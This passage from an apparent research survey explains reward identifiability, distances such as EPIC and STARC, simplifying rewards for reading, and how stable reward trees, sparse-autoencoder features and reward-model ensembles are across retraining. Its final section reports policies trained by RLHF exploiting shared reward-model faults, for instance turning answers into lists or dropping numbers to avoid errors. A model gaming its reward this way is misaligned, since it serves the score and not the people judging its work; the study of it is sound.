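*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) builds on a 1999 proof that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. The proof also shows that any other addition to the reward changes the best policies for some reward and some environment. Adding a constant c(x) to the reward for each prompt x is a special case of potential shaping, if we treat the prompt as the starting state, with a potential of −c(x), and the finished answer as the end.

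Preference data can sometimes reveal shaping. Complete walks from A to End have the same totals under both rewards, so comparing them does not reveal shaping. But if judges compare single steps, the original reward predicts that they prefer "B to End" with a probability of 73 per cent, whereas the shaped one predicts that they almost always prefer "A to B".

### What unlimited data leaves undetermined

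*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much a developer could learn about a reward from unlimited data of various kinds, assuming the developer knows exactly how the data arise from the true reward. Collecting more judgements cannot resolve anything that remains undetermined under these conditions.

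When an action has several possible outcomes, reward can be redistributed among them without changing the average. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for either outcome, and another gives 0 for X and 2 for Y. Both average 1 point, so an agent choosing between actions has no reason to behave differently under them.

| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
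|---|---|---|
| A perfect expert's choices in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| The choices of an expert who makes random errors, fewer when they cost more | Potential shaping and redistribution among outcomes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; rewards for steps the agent can't reach | Yes |
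| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Scale and rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments much more | Not always |

Noisy comparisons can reveal more than error-free ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so their error rate shows how large the gap is. Judges who never err reveal only the order. The extra information is available only if the noise follows the assumed formula and each pair is compared many times.

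The last column applies only while the environment stays the same. Suppose the chance of outcome Y falls from 50 to 10 per cent. The action is still worth 1 point under the first reward function but only 0.2 under the second, so if a safe alternative is worth 0.5, the best action now depends on which function is used. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the data don't determine how reward is distributed among outcomes, and a new environment behaves differently in enough places, a reward function that fits the data perfectly can imply almost any behaviour there.

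Preference data have an advantage over demonstrations here. A judge who sees one recording that ends in X and another that ends in Y can say which is better, so comparisons can help determine how the reward divides between them. They still leave open the rewards of steps that were impossible in the original environment and become possible later.

Gleave and colleagues give a simpler case in which a reward works only while nothing changes. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite.

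### The same preferences with different best actions

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show how error-free comparisons can fail even when the environment never changes. An agent chooses between a safe action that pays 0 and a risky one that has an equal chance of winning or losing. Losing costs 10 points. Consider two rewards for winning:

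| Reward for winning | Judges' ranking of outcomes | Average value of the risk | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Win, safe, lose | +0.5 | Risky |
| 9 | Win, safe, lose | −0.5 | Safe |

Judges who always choose the outcome with the higher reward will give the same answers in both cases. Both rewards are therefore perfectly accurate on any number of comparisons, yet they train agents to do opposite things. A reader who saw only one of them could not tell from its accuracy that the reward of 11 could just as easily have been 9.

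In principle, noise in the judgements would distinguish the two. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge would mistakenly choose "safe" over "win" about once in 60,000 comparisons if winning is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. A developer would need tens of thousands of judgements on this one pair to see the difference. The difference would be much easier to see with noisier judges: if every reward were a tenth of the size, judges would choose "win" 75 per cent of the time in the first case and 71 per cent in the second.

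Adding a constant to the reward at every step can also be harmful. If an agent receives −1 point per step until it reaches a goal, the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 points to every step makes the reward +1 per step, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal for as long as possible. But if judges only compare clips of equal length, the constant adds the same amount to both clips, so every preference probability stays the same. This is consistent with the result of Skalse and colleagues for noisy comparisons of fragments, because their unlimited data include fragments of different lengths.

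A chatbot's answer usually gets one score, so adding a constant to the reward shifts the score of every possible answer equally and doesn't change how they compare. If an agent can decide how many scored steps to take, the constant is added at every step, so it can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Knox and colleagues found that the standard method performed catastrophically in small grid tasks of this kind unless they added a fix. They suggest this may be partly why researchers often force every episode to have the same length.

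### What judges think will happen next

The standard method assumes that people compare clips by the sum of the rewards within them. Knox and colleagues doubt this. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, while another shows a car avoiding a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

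Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. They prove that unlimited preferences of this kind, even without noise, determine a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. In the gambling example, a person who judges by regret rates winning and losing equally, because both follow from the same decision, and prefers them to the safe outcome only if the gamble was worth taking. The regret model also predicted real people's preferences better in a delivery game.

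If people do judge by regret but the developer assumes that they add up rewards, the reward model learns the optimal advantage instead of the reward, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). The optimal advantage is 0 for a best action and negative for a worse one. In the walk from A to End, both steps through B would score 0 and the shortcut would score −0.5. This is the original reward with a potential of 1 at both A and B, so it still leads to the best route. But a person who read it as a plain reward would find nothing in it that favours reaching End.

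The regret model assumes that judges know which actions are best. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure at the right of a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot that leaves the grid on the left reappears on the right, and so prefers a clip in which it moves left. A learning algorithm that assumes the person understands the grid will infer that there is something valuable at the left edge.

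Their alternative fits two functions to the judge's choices: a reward for what happens in the clip, and the judge's estimate of how well things will go afterwards. This can recover the right reward even when the estimate is wrong. In chess, for example, a judge may prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen only because that usually leads to a win. A reward model without the second function may give points for taking queens, and someone inspecting it could easily mistake the judge's belief about how to win for a goal.

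### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Researchers have designed distances between reward functions that ignore some of these harmless differences. Subtracting one reward from another and measuring the size of the result doesn't work, because a reward can be far from its double, which ranks all policies the same way. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs can also be close together, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

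Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, has two stages. It first puts each reward into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the average is over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. If B has a potential of 5, every reward for leaving B is 5 points lower. The average reward for leaving B is then also 5 points lower, and subtracting that average restores the missing points. The same happens in reverse for steps into B. The second stage calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of steps, which removes differences in scale:

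distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

For single answers, the standard form amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score. If we treat each of the ten pairs as a separate prompt, every answer is half a unit above or below average in both length and sourcing. The two measures agree in eight pairs and conflict in two, so their correlation is 0.6 and the distance between the length and sourcing rewards is 0.45. For the pair containing the 1,000-word answer with no sources, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1. The distance therefore depends heavily on which answers the developer includes. Two length rewards, one of them capped at 500 words, have a distance of 0 on any set of answers under 500 words.

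Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by training on the wrong function:

loss ≤ 16K × (size of the true reward) × distance ÷ (1 − γ).

K depends on how well the chosen steps cover what the trained agents will do, and it grows if the agents often take steps that are rare in the set. An even spread over every possible step always gives a finite K, but K can be as high as 4,096 with only 32 states and four actions, and the limit may then be too loose to be useful. Broad coverage has another drawback for learned rewards because, as *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out, EPIC's averages include steps unlike anything in the training data, where a learned reward may be inaccurate.

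*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that EPIC can also give a positive distance between rewards that rank all policies identically. It introduces a family of distances that remove the effects of both potential shaping and redistribution among outcomes, then rescale each reward and measure the gap. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss, so a small distance guarantees a small loss and a large one guarantees that some change of policy would do serious harm. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with actual regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC.

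However, STARC requires information about how the environment works, and its results apply to that environment. Estimates from samples can also be far off. In a simulated task of reaching a target, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is 0. The estimates were in the right order, with 1.4 for an unrelated reward and 1.7 for an opposite one, but a developer who saw only the 0.9 might have concluded that the reward and its shaped copy conflicted.

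These distances partly address the worry that inspecting one model shows too little. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models that are close together and inspecting one from each group, because the limit on losses means that some of what the reader learns also applies to the rest. This works only if the models are close on the inputs that policies will reach, which has to be measured on trained models.

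### Simplifying a reward before reading it

A developer can use a distance to check whether two reward functions differ, but not to learn what either one rewards. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) propose replacing a learned reward with the simplest equivalent one and inspecting that instead. They train a small network to choose the potentials, aiming for a reward that is either mostly close to zero or changes little from one step to the next.

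Jenner and Gleave tested their simplification method on a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 1 at a single goal square. They added complicated shaping, including random potentials, which made the goal hard to find in a plot of the rewards, and the method recovered something close to the original. It worked less well on learned rewards. A reward learned from comparisons on the grid still looked very noisy after simplification. On a task where a car has to climb a hill, the learned rewards became much clearer but kept some noise. Because the method had removed nearly all the complexity from shaped versions of the true reward, Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in what the model learned.

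Potential shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy easier or harder to find. An agent trained on the original reward may therefore behave differently from one trained on the simplified version, and a developer who reads the simplified version could miss a reason for the agent's failure. The method also keeps some differences that don't matter, because it allows only changes that leave the best policy the same in every possible environment.

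The simplest version may not be unique either. In the walk from A to End, the route through B is worth 1 and the shortcut 0.5. Choosing different potentials for A and B produces three equivalent rewards, each with a single value that isn't zero:

| Potential of A | Potential of B | A to B | B to End | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

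A reader would say that the first reward function rewards reaching B, the second rewards finishing from B, and the third punishes the shortcut. All three are equally simple, and an agent should behave the same under each. A developer can learn from any one of them that the route through B is worth half a point more than the shortcut, but can't tell which description matches what the judges had in mind.

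## Whether the explanation survives retraining

The three rewards for the walk from A to End have different descriptions but lead an agent along the same route. Retraining a reward model can likewise change only its description, or it can also change which behaviour the model rewards. In both cases, anyone who relied on the old description has to examine the new model from scratch.

In *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, Turney describes using decision trees to find rules that predict low yield in a factory. The engineers had good reasons to think that the causes of low yield stayed much the same, but different batches of data from the same process produced radically different trees. The engineers lost confidence in the trees, even when Turney could show that they were accurate.

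### How one judgement can change a whole tree

The usual algorithms grow a tree one split at a time, and each split determines which examples the later splits separate. When two candidates for the first split are nearly tied, a few examples determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the tree changes with that choice.

For example, suppose a developer has 100 comparisons between answers that are either long or short, and either sourced or unsourced:

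| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Long, sourced | Short, unsourced | 61 |
| Long, sourced | Long, unsourced | 9 |
| Long, sourced | Short, sourced | 9 |
| Long, unsourced | Short, sourced | 11 |
| Short, sourced | Long, unsourced | 10 |

A split on length ranks 61 + 9 + 11 = 81 comparisons correctly, and a split on sourcing ranks 61 + 9 + 10 = 80, so the algorithm splits on length first. This leaves the nine comparisons between two long answers tied, so the next split divides the long answers by sourcing. The finished tree gives the most reward to long sourced answers, less to long unsourced ones and the least to short ones. It ranks 90 comparisons correctly, and no further split improves on that.

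Suppose one judge who preferred a long unsourced answer had chosen the short sourced one instead. Sourcing would then rank 81 comparisons correctly and length 80, so the algorithm would split on sourcing first. The next split would divide the sourced answers by length, because the remaining ties would be between them. This tree would also rank 90 comparisons correctly, but it would put short sourced answers second and all unsourced answers last. Changing one judgement in 100 would therefore lead a reader to conclude that sourcing matters most, not length.

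*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) connects this instability to the Rashomon effect, as Breiman did. Turney adds that correlated features often cause near-ties, because splitting on either one divides the examples in almost the same way. Length and sourcing are correlated in this example, and may well be in real preference data.

### Similar predictions and similar rules

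A retrained tree can differ from the old one in its predictions, its rules or both. Turney compares predictions, defining the agreement between two models as the probability that they give the same output for a random input. The stability of a training method is the average agreement between models trained on separate samples of the same size. To estimate stability, a developer splits the data in half at random, trains a model on each half, compares their outputs on random inputs, and repeats with new splits. With 10,000 random inputs, the estimated agreement between two given models has a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point.

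How often the length-first and sourcing-first trees agree depends on where the inputs come from. They agree on 79 of the 100 comparisons, but on only three of the six kinds of pair that the four kinds of answer can form. They rank a long unsourced answer and a short sourced one in opposite orders. The length-first tree also scores all short answers the same, and the sourcing-first tree scores all unsourced answers the same. If every kind of pair is equally likely, the trees agree only 50 per cent of the time.

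Turney recommends comparing models on inputs spread evenly over all combinations of features, because when two features are correlated in the data, a rule about one can look the same as a rule about the other. Turney's example is the definition of a person as a featherless biped, which also fits a plucked chicken. An even spread can include combinations that never occur, which may make two models look more different than they are in practice. A developer can calculate the difference on both the evenly spread inputs and the original data, since a trained policy may produce answers that were rare in the data.

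Agreement doesn't depend on how a tree is written. If both trees in the example had a fourth leaf, they would divide the answers into the same four groups, whichever test came first. But a reader can't tell from a figure of 79 per cent which rules changed or by how much.

Bertsimas and Digalakis measure the rules directly. They describe a tree as a set of paths, each leading from the first split to a leaf. A path allows a certain range for each feature and ends in an output. For numerical features, the distance between two paths is

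sum over features of (gap between upper limits + gap between lower limits) ÷ (2 × full range of the feature), plus λ if the outputs differ.

For a feature with categories, the distance is the share of categories that only one of the paths allows. The method then pairs the paths of the two trees to minimize the total. If one tree has more paths, each unpaired path adds a penalty that depends on how much of the features' ranges it covers. Finally, the researchers divide the total by 2ᴰ(2D + λ), an upper limit for trees of the same depth D. Setting λ to 2D gives the ranges and the outputs equal weight.

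In the example, D is 2 and λ is 4, so the upper limit is 32. If we treat the three levels of reward as the outputs, the best pairing matches the leaves with the same level:

| Reward | Length-first tree | Sourcing-first tree | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Long, sourced | Long, sourced | 0 |
| Medium | Long, unsourced | Short, sourced | 2 |
| Low | Short | Unsourced | 1 |

The total is 3, or about 9 per cent of the limit. The limit is very loose, so two trees can suggest different priorities and still have a distance this low. When Bertsimas and Digalakis moved the thresholds in a tree by an average of half their range, the distance averaged only 12.5 per cent.

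### What a stable tree costs in accuracy

Bertsimas and Digalakis tested their approach on six medical datasets. In one, they predicted whether a sarcoma, a rare cancer, would return after treatment. They grew a tree from half the data using standard cross-validation, then grew another from the full data. The second tree had two levels of tests instead of four and used two features instead of five. The distance between the trees was 11.21 per cent. With a method designed for stability, the distance was 0.18 per cent. The old and new trees used the same features and differed only in one threshold, which moved by about 7 per cent of its range.

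The method grows many trees from resampled versions of an early batch of data, and many more from resampled versions of the full data. It then calculates each later tree's average distance to the early trees. A tree with a low average is stable, meaning it resembles many of the trees the developer might have obtained earlier. The method discards a tree if another is at least as good on both stability and accuracy and clearly better on at least one. This left about five trees per dataset on average, and never more than nine.

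Across the six datasets, choosing the most stable of these trees over the most accurate reduced the average distance by 38 per cent, from 4.06 to 2.51 per cent. The stable trees also had 22 per cent fewer nodes, but their AUC was lower, at 0.76 instead of 0.80. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, so this is comparable to a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons falling from 80 to 76 per cent.

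A developer who chooses a stable tree might lose less accuracy than the comparison with the best tree on held-out data suggests, because part of that tree's lead may be luck. In three of the six datasets, the most stable tree had a higher average AUC than the tree chosen by standard cross-validation.

The researchers also recorded which feature each tree used for its first split. The table shows how often the most common choice appeared, with the number of patients who had the outcome calculated from the published percentages:

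| Dataset | Patients | Patients with the outcome | Trees with the most common first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to the spleen | 35,954 | about 2,190 | 100% |
| Balloon treatment for severe bleeding | 10,000 | about 3,130 | 81% |
| Heart valve replacement | 2,148 | about 330 | 63% |
| Thrombosis after vein treatment | 21,549 | about 340 | 60% |
| Sarcoma | 930 | about 150 | 47% |
| Breast cancer | 569 | about 210 | 39% |

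The total number of patients is a poor guide to stability here. The thrombosis dataset is ten times the size of the heart valve dataset, but both have about the same number of patients with the outcome, and their first splits were about equally stable. The breast cancer features include the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei, which are nearly interchangeable, so near-ties are likely. Similarly, the stability of a reward tree may depend on how many comparisons separate the correlated features. In the example with 100 comparisons, only 21 put length and sourcing in direct conflict.

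Stability is useful only alongside accuracy. As Turney notes, a model that always gives the same output is perfectly stable, and RoboCar's corridor rule might well return if the developer collected more recordings in the same way. But when a method is stable, a large change in its tree is evidence that the process behind the data has changed. With an unstable method, a developer who sees a new first split can't tell whether people's preferences have changed or a near-tie between splits has gone the other way.

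### What we know about reward trees

Neither Bewley and Lecue nor Bewley and colleagues measured how similar their reward trees were across runs, but their papers include several relevant observations.

The algorithm estimates a return for each trajectory before it grows a tree. When Bewley and Lecue used the Bradley-Terry model for this step, a single wrong label often reordered the trajectories dramatically. Most trajectories had scores near zero, while a few had scores several orders of magnitude larger. This is probably because the Bradley-Terry model has no finite best score for a trajectory that has won every comparison, since a higher score always makes those wins more probable. A single loss to a weaker trajectory can bring the score back down. With about 600 labels per task, many trajectories probably appeared in only a few comparisons, so one mistake could have a large effect.

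Bewley and Lecue switched to a least-squares method, which spread the scores more evenly and was less sensitive to mistakes. Bewley and colleagues later went back to the Bradley-Terry model and found that the choice of method made little difference. However, they rescaled the scores, used each trajectory in about ten comparisons, and had no mistakes in the labels for their main experiments. The earlier problem could therefore return when people make the judgements and see each trajectory only a few times.

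Turney suggests that a method could become more stable by keeping its previous model and weighing it against the new one. The original reward tree algorithm did something similar during training, but it also kept poor early rules. When Bewley and colleagues instead regrew the tree from scratch at each update, the rules still tended to stabilize.

Successive trees used almost the same data, so any similarity between them is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem. The last update added only about five comparisons to the previous 995. A tree that stays the same after this update might still change a great deal if the developer collected 1,000 new comparisons.

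Parts of a tree can also settle at different times. Bewley and Lecue followed one run of FoodLava, a task in which an agent must avoid lava and reach food in the corner of a maze. One leaf kept the same boundaries from the second of ten updates onwards. But between the eighth update and the tenth, the algorithm split the region around the food, merged it and split it again. The final boundaries, at 7.95 and 8.06, were very close to the true edges of the food region, which were at 8 in both directions. If the run had stopped two updates earlier, a reader would have seen different boundaries for the most important leaf.

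The two lunar landing trees are the clearest case of a large change. One of the researchers gave the same number of judgements in both runs, but the judgements continued until episode 100 in the first run and episode 190 in the second. Only the second tree rewarded a slow descent. Anyone who had published the first tree as an account of what this person wanted would have had to withdraw it.

However, this comparison doesn't show how much the trees would change by chance. It included only one run of each kind, and the runs differed in labelling schedule, agent behaviour and recordings. The later tree was also better, so part of the change was probably a correction from seeing more of the agent's mistakes.

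Some broad patterns may be more stable than individual rules. In the trees that Bewley and Lecue learned from people, every rule concerned the state of the task, such as a position, speed or distance, and none concerned an action, such as engine power or steering angle. This held across four tasks, for both the 62 survey participants and the single researcher. Bewley and Lecue are wary of generalising from this result. The judges watched videos, which show a craft's position more clearly than its control inputs, so presenting the behaviour another way might give a different result.

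The tree's structure can also change without new data. Bewley and Lecue found that the final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to α, the penalty for each leaf. They used one value for all four tasks to avoid choosing the most flattering result for each.

These repeated experiments don't show whether a reader would find the same explanation after retraining. When Bewley and Lecue used a fixed set of recordings, all five agents in each experiment trained on the same tree, so the differences between them came from reinforcement learning alone. Bewley and colleagues grew ten separate trees for each task, but compared them by regret and by how closely they matched the true reward. Their tests with noisy labels also measured performance. An agent can perform about equally well under trees with different rules, so similar performance doesn't show that the trees offer the same explanation.

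A developer could test this directly by keeping the trajectories fixed, resampling the comparisons, growing a new tree from each sample, and recording how often each feature supplies the first split. This would take fairly little compute and wouldn't require training any agents. The developer could also calculate Turney's agreement on new pairs of trajectories. Tree distance would need some changes, because rewards have no fixed scale and trees with equivalent rewards can have different paths. A second test could also collect new trajectories, to show whether the explanation survives a complete repeat of the process.

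### Sparse features and the random seed

Reward trees grown from the same features can at least be described in the same terms, but sparse autoencoders may not be, because each learns its own dictionary of features. If a developer trains a new autoencoder, it may lack the features used in the old explanation.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether features survive retraining by training autoencoders on the same language model and text, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize average similarity. Each feature has one direction for detecting a pattern and another for reconstructing the model's activity. A pair counted as shared if both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical.

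Separately trained autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30 per cent of them. For a much smaller model, with about 33,000 features per autoencoder, the figure was 42 per cent. Across nine autoencoders trained on the smaller model, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions, so a good description is little evidence that a feature will reappear.

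In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2, an early language model. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders contained a similar one. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

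Features recurred much more often here than Paulo and Belrose found in Llama. The matching method probably explains little of the difference, because Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly identical results with one-to-one pairing. Dictionary size may explain more, since Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less.

The stable features also mattered more to the language model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of features and measured how well the rest reproduced the model's activity and how well the model then predicted the next token. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features were active less often, but removing the stable features still did far more damage.

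The word "substring" also appeared more often in descriptions of unstable features (39 per cent) than of stable ones (11 per cent), while "phrase" appeared less often (4 per cent against 32 per cent). GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88 per cent accuracy. A developer who reads that a reward depends on a fragment of a word therefore has some reason to doubt that the same feature will reappear after retraining.

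Longer training helped only up to a point. The unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. The type of autoencoder made a larger difference:

| Type | Active features | Activity reproduced | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
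| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

"Activity reproduced" is the share of the variation in the model's activity that the autoencoder reconstructs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active features, and its hierarchical version trains with several such limits at once. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. The ReLU version penalises the features' total activity. As with the medical trees, the most stable option was less accurate.

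Both studies found that a higher limit on active features made TopK autoencoders less stable. The limit in the larger SARM was three times the highest in the table, which suggests that many of its features would change with a new seed. But SARM's autoencoder took input only from the ends of sentences, a setup that neither study tested.

### The same reward in different features

A feature can disappear even though the information it carried is still there. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs lay in much the same region of the model's activity. The autoencoders seemed to use different axes for that region, just as two maps of a city can use different grids.

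This can change an explanation without changing any score. Suppose a language model represents an answer by two numbers, 3 and 1, and the reward is twice the first number. One dictionary has a feature for each number, so the reward is

2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6.

Another dictionary uses axes turned by 45 degrees. Its features have activities of 2.83 and 1.41, and a weight of 1.41 on each gives the same reward:

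1.41 × 2.83 + 1.41 × 1.41 = 6, after rounding.

A reader of the first dictionary would say that only one of the two features matters, while a reader of the second would say that both matter equally. Real autoencoders are more complicated because few features can be active at once, but Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, whereas the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers note that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real language model.

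Neither study tested a reward model, and features that matter little for predicting text could still matter for a reward. Judges may care about a rare warning or a stock phrase that has almost no effect on the model's average performance. A developer would need to measure how often the features with the largest reward weights reappear, not just how often the average feature does.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by keeping the autoencoder fixed and retraining only the reward model. They can then compare the weights on the same features before and after. This works less well if the layers beneath the autoencoder are also trained, as they were in SARM, because the same feature may then respond to different text.

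Another option is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of separately trained autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this more stable dictionary reproduced the model's activity almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder, but building it required training several autoencoders first.

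Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained version of GPT-2 with random weights. Descriptions of the autoencoders' features could still score well in automatic tests, but very few of the features were stable across seeds. Retraining can therefore expose a meaningless explanation that looks convincing when a developer inspects only one model.

### Fixed names and changing evidence in ArmoRM

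ArmoRM avoids the problem of changing dictionaries by naming its attributes in advance. It uses a Llama 3 model to represent each answer and calculates 19 scores from that representation, with names such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network sets the weight of each score based on the prompt, and the weighted sum is the final reward. A retrained version would have the same 19 names, but each score might not measure what its name suggests.

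A 2026 audit tested each score separately by checking how often it ranked the preferred answer higher. To pass, a score had to be right on at least 65 per cent of pairs, with a gap in the right direction that was unlikely to be chance. The results depended heavily on the data:

| Dataset | Pairs | Scores that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 800 | 1 of 19 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 17 of 19 |
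| HelpSteer2, overall preferences | 799 | 18 of 19 |

A score can fail this test and still do better than guessing. Two of the scores that failed on Anthropic-HH were right on about 60 per cent of 800 pairs, which is well above chance. The audit also mixed pairs judged on helpfulness with pairs judged on harmlessness. The helpfulness score was right on only 43 per cent of them, perhaps partly because a refusal can be less harmful but also less helpful.

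A score can also measure its attribute well but fail to predict preferences. The verbosity score ranked the preferred answer higher in only 39 per cent of the Anthropic-HH pairs, perhaps because those judges often preferred the less wordy answer. To test what the score measures, the audit selected pairs from HelpSteer2, in which people rated several qualities of each answer separately. The answers in each pair differed by at least two points on one quality and by no more than one point on the others. The verbosity score agreed with the verbosity ratings in 95 per cent of the pairs selected for verbosity. The complexity score agreed with preferences in 38 per cent of the Anthropic-HH pairs, but with the complexity ratings in 86 per cent of the pairs selected for complexity, although there were only 35 of these.

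The helpfulness score did less well, getting 67 per cent of the 200 pairs selected for helpfulness right. Several other scores did slightly better on the same pairs. The helpfulness and correctness scores also ranked 1,600 answers very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A developer therefore can't be sure that a high helpfulness score comes from helpfulness rather than correctness.

Because of this overlap, retraining could change ArmoRM's explanations even though the names of its scores stay the same. When two scores nearly always rise and fall together, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the final reward, so one version could give most of the weight to helpfulness and the next to correctness. The audit examined only one trained copy, so it can't show whether this happens. A developer could find out by training several copies, comparing their weights on the same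 prompts, and repeating the tests on selected pairs for each copy.

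## Whether equally accurate reward models train different agents

Two copies of ArmoRM could divide their weight differently between helpfulness and correctness and still give nearly every answer the same score. Policies trained on either copy should then behave much the same, and only the explanation of the scores would differ. But equally accurate reward models can also give their highest scores to different answers, and policies trained on them could then learn different behavior.

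Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this directly. They pretrained T5, a language model, five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each version five times on the same judgements, again changing only the seed. This produced 25 reward models for each task, and they repeated the process at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

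The 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4 per cent on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2 per cent on conversations with an assistant (standard deviation 0.6 points).

The researchers then used the models for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models gave their top score to the same answer:

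| Task | Answers to choose from | Different pretraining | Same pretraining | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 2 | 78% | 86% | 50% |
| Summaries | 16 | 40% | 57% | 6% |
| Summaries | 64 | 26% | 43% | 2% |
| Conversations | 2 | 81% | 86% | 50% |
| Conversations | 16 | 44% | 55% | 6% |

With two answers, reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on which ranked first roughly one time in five. With 16, they disagreed more than half the time for both tasks at every size. Prompt constants can't explain the disagreement, because they don't affect which answer ranks first.

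Different choices do little harm if the answers are about equally good, and the scores suggest that this was partly the case. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points above its average for a single summary. Based on scores from models with other pretraining runs, the same improvement was 1.68 points, about three quarters as much. Some gap is inevitable, since choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours answers that the model has overrated. The other models' scores still suggest that most of the improvement was real, although those models could all have been wrong in the same way.

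Reward models that were equally accurate on the original comparisons were not interchangeable for training. At intervals during RLHF on the summary task, the researchers sampled five summaries for each prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar as training went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak. Reward models with different pretraining agreed least.

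### Faults that every copy shares

If reward models make different mistakes, combining them should help, because when one model scores an answer too highly, the others may not. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to select the best of 64 summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the selected summary with an ordinary one. The larger model scored the selected summary higher 85.3 per cent of the time when a single model made the selection, 87.3 per cent when the selection used the average of five models with the same pretraining, and 90.0 per cent when the five had different pretraining.

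The benefit was larger when training optimized the reward more strongly. On the conversation task with the smallest reward models, reducing the penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered the larger model's score for the resulting policy from 1.43 to −0.35 with a single reward model and from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining. With an ensemble of separately pretrained models, the score fell only from 1.51 to 1.22.

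But all these scores came from a judge trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their faults. A separate language model that was not trained on that data found more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

Some faults remained even with the separately pretrained ensembles. About 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the conversation data were lists, so the judges had shown no obvious preference for lists. After RLHF, about half of the answers were lists when the policy was trained with the ensemble or with any of three of the five individual reward models. With the ensemble, summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, every policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because these contained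 fewer claims that could be wrong.

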